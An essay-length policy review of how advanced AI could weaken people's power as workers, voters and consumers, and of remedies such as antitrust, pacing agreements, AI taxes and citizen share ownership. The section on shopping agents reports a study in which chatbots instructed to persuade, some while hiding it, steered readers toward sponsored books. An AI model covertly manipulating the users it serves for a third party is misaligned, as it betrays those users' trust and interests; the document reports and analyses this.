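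Trammell and Patel also argue that people may have power because they can cause damage, even if nobody needs what they produce. The rebels in Oman had this kind of power. But it would be frightening for a democracy to rely on it, particularly if any angry group could threaten everyone else with a biological weapon. Mowshowitz doubts this power would last, since AI would soon be better at violence than people. He expects voters without economic or military strength to lose control of the state.

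Pensioners are limited evidence that voting can protect people whose work is not needed. They live in countries that still need workers, and most of those workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. Human officials count the votes, and anyone trying to overthrow an elected government would need human soldiers. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people if the whole population were in the pensioners' position and machines replaced the officials and soldiers.

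Taxing AI to support everyone would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people more dependent on the state. A government that relied less on its citizens' taxes would have less reason to worry about their cooperation, while they would need its goodwill to keep receiving payments. Imas also worries that an elected official could cut off a basic income when people had no jobs to go back to. He thinks giving people capital of their own would be safer.

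People could keep some kinds of power to refuse even if the economy no longer needed their work. Amodei's main fear about automated weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". A country could require many human officers to approve the use of armed drones, even though the drones could act without them, so that the officers could refuse. But such a rule would slow the army down, and a government at war, or afraid of its own people, would be tempted to drop it.

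## If AI agents replace human customers

A clerk whose strike would achieve nothing can still take her money to another shop. AI could change this power to leave in two ways. People may keep their incomes and let AI agents do the buying, which could make it easier or harder to leave a bad seller. Or people may lose their wages and have little money to take elsewhere.

### Agents that make it easier to leave

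Customers often stay with a bad seller because leaving is a nuisance. Suppose finding a better electricity contract takes three hours, and a customer values her time at $25 an hour. Her supplier can overcharge her by up to $75 over the length of the contract before looking is worth her time. If an agent can compare every tariff and fill in the forms for 50 cents, the supplier risks losing her once it overcharges by more than 50 cents.

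In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to lower many of the costs of using markets that Coase described. An agent can ask dozens of sellers for quotes at once and haggle for weeks, because it costs little to run. It can also avoid mistakes that sellers profit from, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match the customer's usage. But the internet left most price differences between sellers in place, though many economists had expected it to remove them. Sellers can respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. Agents may also match people so well with particular products that each seller faces less competition for its own customers.

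Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day, less than their costs, and made up the difference with a refuelling fee and an optional extra that renters had to cancel online. In preliminary tests, renters without an assistant read the terms on 82.5 per cent of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. An assistant with authority to cancel raised the cancellation rate to 97 per cent.

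Half the renters then got an assistant. With the companies' prices and fees frozen, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. When the companies could respond, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate by about $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from renters who booked a car when they would otherwise have paid for taxis. Renters without assistants also faced the higher daily rate, but they benefited from the lower fees, because a company that cuts a fee cuts it for everyone. Their spending rose by about 40 cents a day, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

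The simulated renters read the small print hundreds of times as often as real shoppers do, so the dollar amounts may not apply to real markets. The companies also rarely used an effective defence, which was to accept cancellations only by phone. When one did, renters with assistants cancelled in time on just 13 per cent of rentals.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that better information can even raise prices. Suppose a maker of mid-range headphones can sell to 100 keen buyers at $50, or to those buyers and 40 bargain hunters at $36. It earns slightly more at $36, so it charges that. Then an AI assistant starts showing the bargain hunters a cheaper brand from another website, and the maker would have to charge $30 to keep them. It earns more by giving them up and charging the keen buyers $50, which is $14 more than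 they paid before.

### Agents that choose which sellers people see

How much an agent helps its user depends partly on who provides it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for one person across many shops, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent may do a better job on that platform because it has data and tools that outside agents lack. But it can favour the platform's own products and leave out a cheaper shop.

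Platforms can also keep other companies' agents out. According to Guo and colleagues, Amazon's Buy for Me service can purchase tens of millions of products from other merchants' websites. But in November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon for Perplexity's users.

Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, distinguish this danger from the danger of an agent so popular that it can shut out sellers. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, give some idea of what such an agent could do. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time in two rows, and asked three AI models to pick a good one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. None of the models chose certain brands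 of stapler.

Allouah and colleagues also shuffled the products and varied their prices and ratings. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4 with Claude and 1.4 with Gemini. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini with the official release, the products' market shares changed substantially. The models tested date from 2025, and real users would usually say more about what they want. Still, if most people shopped through one agent, a routine update could ruin a seller even if customers' preferences stayed the same.

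The provider could also steer customers deliberately. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
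| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive and there were no labels. When the chatbot hid its aim, only 14.6 per cent did. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so the experiment measured how easily a chatbot can redirect people, not how much this harms them. People might also resist more when choosing a mortgage than a book. But a customer who doesn't realise her agent is working for somebody else has no reason to change agents.

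People may not notice that their agent is weak, either. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of its employees let Claude trade their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. In parallel trial runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a large difference when the median price was $12. Yet people rated both models' deals equally fair. The participants were colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls, so people with weak agents could do much worse in a market with professional sellers.

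*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the worries behind *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group. A dominant agent provider could charge merchants high commissions, favour those that pay, and use what it knows about each person to help set the price that person sees. A shop can refuse to pay a 20 per cent commission if one agent brings it a tenth of its customers, but probably not if that agent brings nine tenths. Colville adds that a company controlling people's access to essential services could use that control for political coercion.

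Colville's case that a few companies will dominate rests mainly on distribution. Google, for example, can connect its agent to its email, maps, browser and phones, and newcomers have nothing similar. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that France's competition authority had warned of lock-in and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 84 per cent of AI agents. The authority did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Three strong rivals may be enough to protect customers who can move their records and preferences from one agent to another. Microsoft's poor results with its assistant suggest that owning a popular product does not guarantee success with an agent.

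Agents could make boycotts much easier. With a single instruction, a person could have her agent avoid companies that use forced labour, and the agent could check who owns each brand. But she would rely on the agent's provider to carry out her instruction, even when it applied to the provider itself or one of its advertisers.

### When people lose the income they spend

An honest agent is of little use to someone with no money. One person's spending is another's income, so lower wages affect sellers too. Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners 20 per cent, the rates Imas used in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Together they spend 62 on consumption and save 38. Firms and the government borrow or invest those savings to buy things like machines, buildings and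 weapons, which brings total spending back to 100.

If AI replaces many workers and wages fall to 20% of income, the result depends on what happens to the owners' extra savings.

| | Before | After, if the extra savings are all spent | After, if firms and government still spend 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 11.5 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 80 | 46.1 |
| Consumption by workers | 54 | 18 | 10.4 |
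| Consumption by owners | 8 | 16 | 9.2 |
| Spending by firms and government | 38 | 66 | 38 |
| **Total spending** | **100** | **100** | **57.6** |

If firms and the government raise their spending from 38 to 66, total demand doesn't fall, but workers' part of it drops from 54 to 18. If they still spend only 38, sales fall, firms cut production, and incomes keep shrinking until people save only 38. By then the economy has lost more than two fifths of its income, although it could still produce as much as before.

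### Why a general collapse is unlikely

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario in which AI causes a crash of this kind by late 2027. In the scenario, companies lay off office workers, the workers spend less, and companies respond by using more AI to cut costs. According to Fortune (2026), Citrini called this a feedback loop "with no natural brake" and pointed out that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

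Imas uses a story about an island of 100 workers and 10 owners to show what a collapse would require. Machines take over all the fishing and coconut picking, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the machines produce 200 items when they could produce 10,000. This can happen only if the owners reach a point where they want nothing more and see no reason to invest what they don't spend.

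Imas doubts that both conditions would hold. When people have enough of one thing, they find other things to buy. The price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. Nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light, but people started buying other things, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Imas also expects that governments would step in before demand fell that far.

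In one of Imas's examples, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent to prevent a slump, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many new profitable investments appear. Extra savings normally push down interest rates until firms want to borrow them, but rates may not be able to fall far enough. If they can't, output in the example drops from 100 to about 37.

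Advanced AI might itself be a source of demand. In their conversation with Patel, Imas said that Trammell had found the conditions for a collapse very implausible, and that this was the point of the essay. Patel thought it would be crazy for investors to have AI that could do any job and not build more data centres to run it. Albrecht made a similar objection to Citrini's scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, arguing that large technology companies were already adding to demand by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. He added that falling prices would naturally limit a collapse, and cheaper goods do let people buy more with whatever income they have left.

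A long slump still seems possible if wages fall quickly and investors lose confidence at the same time, as they might in an AI bust. But it would happen because owners failed to spend or invest their income, and governments can partly make up for that by spending more.

### What each firm gains and all firms lose

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition can still push firms to automate more than is good for them. Suppose ten firms sell to their own and one another's workers. A firm that replaces one worker with AI saves $20,000 a year, but the worker then spends $25,000 less on the ten firms' products. If the lost sales are spread evenly, that firm loses $2,500 and comes out $17,500 ahead, while the other nine lose $22,500 between them. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $25,000.

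Every firm can foresee this, but each still does better by automating, whatever the others do. A monopolist would bear the whole $25,000 loss, so it would keep the worker. In the model, the more firms there are, the further their choices move from what would be best for them as a group. Competition then weakens customers' ability to exit, because it helps take away the income that lets them choose between sellers.

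In the basic model, owners spend nothing on their own firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem remains when owners spend some of their income on those products. But money that leaves one market can be spent in another, so a restaurant chain may lose its lunch customers while a company that builds data centres gains. The argument is therefore more convincing for businesses that sell to ordinary people than for the whole economy, where total demand might not fall even if the argument is right.

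### Trade between machine-run firms

Much of the spending that replaced workers' spending would pass between firms. A robot maker buys chips, a chip maker buys robots, and both buy electricity from a company that needs robots and chips. If AI runs all three, they need very little from people. Patel described such an economy as a closed loop. People would pay one another for coffee and concerts, but they would also buy goods from machine-run factories that don't need those services, so more and more of the money would end up with machine-run firms.

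Some human demand would return if the owners spent their profits. Patel cited Mark Zuckerberg as an owner who mostly doesn't, since he could have Meta pay out far more of its profits but prefers that it build data centres. Trammell added that owners who never feel they have enough will save the most, and so will eventually hold most of the wealth. Imas replied that if the returns on new capital fall, owners will have less reason to invest and will consume more.

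Albrecht also quotes the objection that investing in AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. This is right, but the buyers don't have to be the public. A government that wants weapons could keep many factories busy, and so could a few owners with expensive ambitions. Patel mentioned, for example, Elon Musk's talk of building machines on the Moon to launch cargo into space.

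### What consumer choice would be worth

The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, notes that people matter to markets as producers and as consumers. If they lose their wages, they lose much of their importance in both roles. In the example, a boycott by half of all workers would withdraw 27% of spending before wages fall, but only 9% afterwards, even if total demand holds up.

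The loss would also fall on the wrong firms. In 1955 and 1956, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's segregated buses for 381 days. They had made up about three quarters of the passengers, so the bus company lost most of its fares, although it took a federal court ruling to end the segregation. A boycott like that would still hurt a supermarket, but it would hardly affect a company that sells chips to data centres, because the public buys nothing directly from such a company.

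More competition would not solve this, because ten chip makers might compete fiercely for the data centres' business while ignoring what the public wanted. The drug industry has many competing companies, but it has long neglected people who can't pay. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found in 2002 that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs launched between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which mostly affect the poor. Being free to choose among sellers did little for those patients, because few sellers were competing for their business.

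### Whether transfers restore the check

Suppose the government takes 40 of the owners' 80 in tax and gives it to the people who lost their wages. Those people have 60 again and can spend 54, as before. Firms have the same reason to please them, and they can leave a bad seller just as easily. This works only if the government pays in cash. A credit that people can spend only with approved companies would let officials decide which sellers people could switch to.

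Transfers would not remove firms' incentive to automate. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income raises living standards but leaves each firm's gain from replacing a worker unchanged. The number of people who depend on the payment could therefore keep growing, and they could not switch to another government if theirs reduced it.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $1,022 a person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger dividends. Voters could evidently still punish a governor for cutting the dividend, though the state has usually paid less than its old formula would have given.

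Most Alaskans could also get by without the money, because they had jobs. People who lived entirely on such a payment would have the power to take their business elsewhere only as long as they could also vote out a government that threatened their income.

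## Whether competition law and wider ownership can restore the checks

Competition law protects people by keeping enough firms in a market that nobody has to rely on any one of them, and it does this without making people depend on government payments. It mainly restores rivalry, and it helps exit and separation only to the extent that they depend on rivalry. If firms stop needing human workers, or a few very rich people can buy elections, protecting people will also require taxes, wider share ownership and political rules.

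### Merger control

Competition authorities can block large acquisitions or attach conditions to them, which is easier than splitting up a company years later. This power matters most when a market leader wants to buy a small challenger because, as Gilbert and Newbery showed, the leader will often outbid everyone else. Skrmetti and Frazier warn that passive American regulators risk repeating what happened in social media, where a few large companies bought the start-ups that might have replaced them.

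Merger rules tend to miss purchases of companies with low revenue. The EU normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in sales there. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion, but the site's annual revenue is about $150 million. Bologa (2026) reported in *AI Antitrust* on 1 December that European regulators were nevertheless examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to other chip makers. The US Department of Justice was asking whether the deal would tie developers to Nvidia's own software. An EU court is due to rule in December on the review of Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that also fell below the threshold.

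Other inquiries concern how powerful firms behave. According to Bologa, the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to chip makers and now competes with some of them. In December 2025 the European Commission opened cases about Meta's restrictions on rival chatbots in WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' work in its AI answers. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for Google's conduct. The status covers the AI summaries in search results but not Google's Gemini assistant.

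The British authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. Merger control therefore misses some of the ways a large company can gain influence over a developer. It also cannot stop a firm from growing by selling a better product.

### Keeping suppliers and rivals apart

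A cloud company that sells both compute and AI models can squeeze the developers who depend on it. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, analyses this danger as foreclosure, in which a firm denies its rivals supplies or customers. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes separating the layers of the industry, for example by barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 set a precedent by barring American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

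Such separation can also remove competitors. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that Google's move into chips challenges Nvidia. A rule that kept cloud companies out of chip design would protect Nvidia from some of its strongest rivals.

A narrower rule would let a cloud company own an AI developer but require it to offer outside developers the same chips its own researchers get, at the same time and price. This is harder to enforce than a ban, because an outside developer who gets new chips three weeks late may never learn whether the company's researchers also had to wait.

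### Easier switching and wider access

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues for open access to data, compute and models. When OpenAI changed how other companies' software connected to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly changes. Common technical standards would make it easier for customers to switch models, which would help both rivalry and exit.

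Suppose a rival's agent would save a company $2,000 a year, but staff would have to spend $5,000 worth of time giving it the information the current agent already has. The company would take two and a half years to recover the cost of switching. If exporting the current agent's notes and corrections cut that cost to $500, the company would recover it in three months. These exports could expose passwords and trade secrets, so the company would need control over what it transferred.

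Giving competitors access to a leader's data may achieve less. In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but the field experiment on search engines suggested that users' habits and mistaken beliefs protect Google more than its data does.

Public compute would help newcomers who can't afford to rent chips. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres. Anthropic would spend that much in less than a year at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. A fund of this size can support universities and small developers, but probably not a frontier competitor. Goldstein and Salib expect a state-backed developer to displace some private investment, because it would compete with private developers for the same scarce chips and engineers. Officials who allocate public compute can also grant it as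 a favour.

Vitalik Buterin's proposal, mandatory diffusion, would force leading firms' know-how to spread. He cites Europe's common charging socket and bans on noncompete agreements as examples. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, exempting those whose makers share the technology. The proposal targets the main reason a leader might keep pulling ahead. However, a tax on products would not apply to a model that a developer uses only in-house, and a firm that must share every discovery has less reason to pay for research.

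### The case for waiting

Economists and lawyers disagree about when governments should intervene. Beraja and Buera (2026), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, offer a formal argument for waiting. In their model, a new technology attracts many small firms with high costs. Each could make a breakthrough that lets it produce cheaply on a large scale. As some firms succeed, less of the market remains for another large firm, and the small firms give up, a stage economists call a shakeout.

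For the last small firm in an industry, the value of staying is:

value = (π + λV)/(r + λ)

Here π is a small firm's yearly profit, λ is its yearly rate of breakthroughs, V is what it would be worth once large, and r is the interest rate. Suppose the firm loses $1 million a year, λ is 0.1 and r is 5 per cent. If no firm has grown large yet and V is $20 million, staying is worth $6.7 million. If two large firms share the market and V is $8 million, staying is worth minus $1.3 million, so the firm leaves. In that second case, a subsidy of $500,000 a year would raise the value of staying to $2 million, so the firm would keep trying to become the third large one.

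The government needs to pay this subsidy only after the two large firms have emerged, because until then the hope of taking much of the market attracts enough newcomers. Beraja and Buera conclude that a government can wait, provided it commits to doing whatever it takes if the industry becomes too concentrated. Waiting also gives officials time to learn about costs and demand. The argument for waiting is weaker in industries where size makes little difference to costs, because small firms there depend on current sales and may need support from the start.

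Beraja and Buera compared firms at the 90th percentile of size with firms at the 10th to see which kind of industry AI is. The larger firms were about 40 times as big in the median digital or AI industry, and 33 times as big among American car makers when that industry had the most firms. They take this as a sign that governments can wait longer with AI than they could with cars. The comparison is rough, because their source lists about 55 car makers at the peak, while another lists about 275. Adding the missing small car makers would probably raise the figure of 33, perhaps above 40.

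Goldstein and Salib also favour waiting. They think the best remedy might be "nothing, at least for now", even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, because temporary profits pay for research and followers soon copy the results. ICLE's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* adds that the most visible leader in consumer AI is OpenAI, not one of the older technology giants.

### If the government can no longer act

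Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) called waiting a folly and argued for setting rules in advance. Brookings gives a political reason: "If we wait until dominance is complete, the debate will be over." By then, a dominant AI company might have enough money, or enough control over something the government needs, to prevent the firm intervention that Beraja and Buera recommend.

In their model, the dominant firm never changes the law or chooses the officials. The model does cover a government that later refuses to pay as large a subsidy as it promised, in which case it has to start paying earlier. It also covers a dominant firm that blocks newcomers when antitrust law can't stop it. The government then has to be ready to support small firms as soon as the first large one appears, although a credible threat to do so may be enough.

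A rough calculation shows how much the case for waiting depends on the government's ability to stop a dominant firm later. Suppose society would lose 10 in innovation if the government acted now. If the government waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that one firm becomes dominant. Society would then lose 5 if the government stopped that firm and 100 if it failed. The average loss from waiting is about 3 if the government is 95 per cent likely to be able to stop the firm, and about 13 if it is 60 per cent likely. Waiting is the better choice only if the likelihood is above about 70 per cent.

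A government's ability to control AI companies currently looks high in the United States, since the Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. It is probably lower in a small country that runs its public services on a foreign developer's models. It could fall anywhere if AI companies became the main source of tax revenue or military strength.

Winter and Bullock take a middle position in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that the government should keep as many of its options open as possible. For example, a government could require developers to report their strongest internal models, and could hire people able to test them, without yet limiting what anyone may build. That would cost much less than regulating prices or splitting companies, and would make late intervention more likely to work.

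### Competition and caution

Rivalry can also make developers less careful. Suppose two developers are level, and each is considering three months of extra safety tests. Neither loses ground if both run the tests, but if only one does, it falls three months behind. This gives each a reason to skip the tests, and that reason grows stronger as progress speeds up, because the same delay then leaves a developer further behind.

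An agreement to slow down together would solve this problem but might be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. They could treat a pause this way because it is an agreement not to develop or release products. The commitments and inspections that would make a pause work would also help prove in court that an agreement existed. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety.

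Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, because developers who stop to obey a law are not conspiring.

### The proposals to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

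Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relied almost entirely on public statements, including Amodei's remark that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

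Critics accused the companies of using safety to escape competition. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Doctorow (*AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, 2026) argued that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

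Whether pacing would entrench the leaders depends on whom it binds. Followers would catch up if only the leaders slowed down, but today's leaders would stay ahead if everyone had to slow down equally. Requiring everyone to pay for the same inspections would burden small developers most relative to their size. Private coordination has another drawback, even when the motive is good. Hayek argued that independent boards of directors have no collective power, and a standing agreement on who may release what would give them some.

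A narrow exemption would carry less risk. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed one for developers that share information about threats, according to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Developers could then warn one another of an attack without agreeing on release dates. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the authorities to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

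In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei asked for legislation. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that the government have the power to block risky training. Such a law would put the decision in public hands and remove most of the antitrust problem. It would also let officials favour one developer over another, and give developers a strong reason to influence those officials.

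### Open models and dangerous abilities

Publishing a model's parameters helps both rivalry and exit, because the developer can no longer cut off customers or competitors. But nobody can withdraw a published model, so the Commerce Department's order would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the two models the department objected to. A model that helps a small firm write software may also help a criminal break into that software, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

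Buterin proposes building better defences, such as more secure software and earlier detection of epidemics, to make wide access less dangerous. His proposal is more convincing for software flaws, which defenders can sometimes fix in days, than for biological weapons.

Developers could also publish models after a delay, once defenders have had time to prepare. Ordinary customers would keep an alternative to the leading developers, but a year-old model would be little help against an opponent with the newest one.

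### Taxes on AI and on wealth

Taxes can support exit by paying for an income that people keep without a job. They can also support separation by limiting the largest fortunes. Most governments rely heavily on taxing work, however. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national output:

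maximum revenue = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much taxable income from work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 per cent of output when the capital share is one third, but less than 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which AI developers would pay as a percentage of their sales of tokens, the units of AI output. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Cloud companies would check developers' token counts. If that failed, the authorities could apply a standard rate or inspect the model.

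This would be difficult when the cloud company is also the developer, or when a customer runs an open model on its own computers. The tax would also exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax on it, so the tax could help support people who lost their jobs but would hardly discourage firms from replacing them. Nor would it raise much yet. A tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales, at their August 2026 rate, would be about $10 billion a year, while the American federal government collects more than $4 trillion from income and payroll taxes.

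A wealth tax would reduce large fortunes directly. A yearly tax of about 3 per cent would stop a fortune that grows by 8 per cent a year from outgrowing one that grows by 5 per cent. But private AI companies are hard to value, and their owners may move their wealth abroad, as Montesquieu's merchants could, to avoid a tax that voters have approved. Twelve OECD countries had a wealth tax in 1990, but only four had one in 2017.

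### Shares for citizens

Citizens who owned part of the AI industry would have an income that did not depend on an employer or a yearly vote in the legislature. The holdings would have to be large, since a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion is only about $300 per American. Buying shares in Anthropic before its value rose sharply would have helped. Goldstein and Salib object to plans to distribute AI companies' profits to their users now, because the companies are putting all the money into research.

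If the government holds the shares, it gains power over the companies that are supposed to be able to resist it. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, two weeks after President Trump called for its chief executive to resign. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, but a future government might want different terms.

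Giving shares directly to individuals avoids this problem, but ownership can become concentrated again if people sell them. Between 1992 and 1994 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a few rich investors gained control of much of the economy. A fund that paid dividends to everyone but did not let people sell their stakes would be safer. Its members could elect the people who voted its shares, so that neither ministers nor company managers controlled the votes.

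### Campaign limits and utility regulation

Limits on campaign money protect separation by making it harder to turn a fortune into political power. Britain limits a party's spending in a general election to about £34 million, even if it contests every seat. American courts treat independent political spending as free speech, which makes similar limits hard to pass. In 2024 Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs by about three to one, but a federal judge blocked the limit the next year. Spending limits also don't affect influence outside campaigns, such as a chatbot's slanted answers or a government's dependence on one supplier.

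If one firm is likely to dominate regardless of what governments do, governments can regulate it as a public utility. A regulator can limit its prices and make it serve everyone on equal terms. This gives customers who cannot leave some of the protection they would have if they could. A duty to serve everyone would be especially useful if an AI developer might cut off its critics.

Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be disastrous for AI, because officials would have to decide which improvements to pay for when even experts disagree about where the technology is going. Price control can also reward waste. If a regulator allows a return of 8 per cent on investment, a company with $100 billion of data centres can earn $8 billion a year. It can earn $16 billion by doubling that investment, whether or not customers need the extra capacity.

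Regulators may also protect the company they oversee. In 1955 the American telephone regulator upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto a telephone to keep others in the room from overhearing. A court overturned the decision a year later. A duty to serve everyone equally, without price controls, would involve fewer such decisions and suit a changing industry better.

### Acting while people still have leverage

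Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to wider share ownership. Workers who can still stop a port or an office by striking can demand a share of the AI industry, but they will have much less to bargain with once machines do their jobs. Campaign finance limits need the votes of legislators who do not yet owe their seats to AI money. A utility regulator needs engineers who understand the models and don't work for the company it regulates, and they will be harder to find if AI developers employ nearly all of them.

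A later government can repeal an early law, so the form of the law matters too. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to protect the capital of the state's oil fund, and legislators cannot spend it without the voters' approval. The constitution does not protect the yearly dividend, so Governor Walker could cut it in half. A constitutional right to the dividend would have been harder to take away, though it would still have depended on courts and officials to enforce it.

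### Restraining the state

A state that can break up an AI company or take part of its profits can use the same powers to punish the state's critics. It can approve a friendly company's merger and block a hostile one's, or audit a newspaper owner every year. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency now investigating several AI companies. Even a justified inquiry may frighten a company into silence if its executives believe that the president can start or stop it.

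Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse easier to detect and correct. Having several enforcers also helps. American states and private parties can bring their own antitrust cases, so a president who wants to spare a favoured company cannot protect it completely. But companies may then face conflicting demands, and useful safety cooperation may end up in court even when the federal authorities approve of it.

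Courts rely on officials to carry out their judgments. If AI systems under a president's control did the work of tax inspectors, police and soldiers, a court could rule against the president and have nobody to enforce the ruling. Laws that give the state power over AI companies would therefore also need to keep people in some of those jobs and give them a legal right to refuse unlawful orders.
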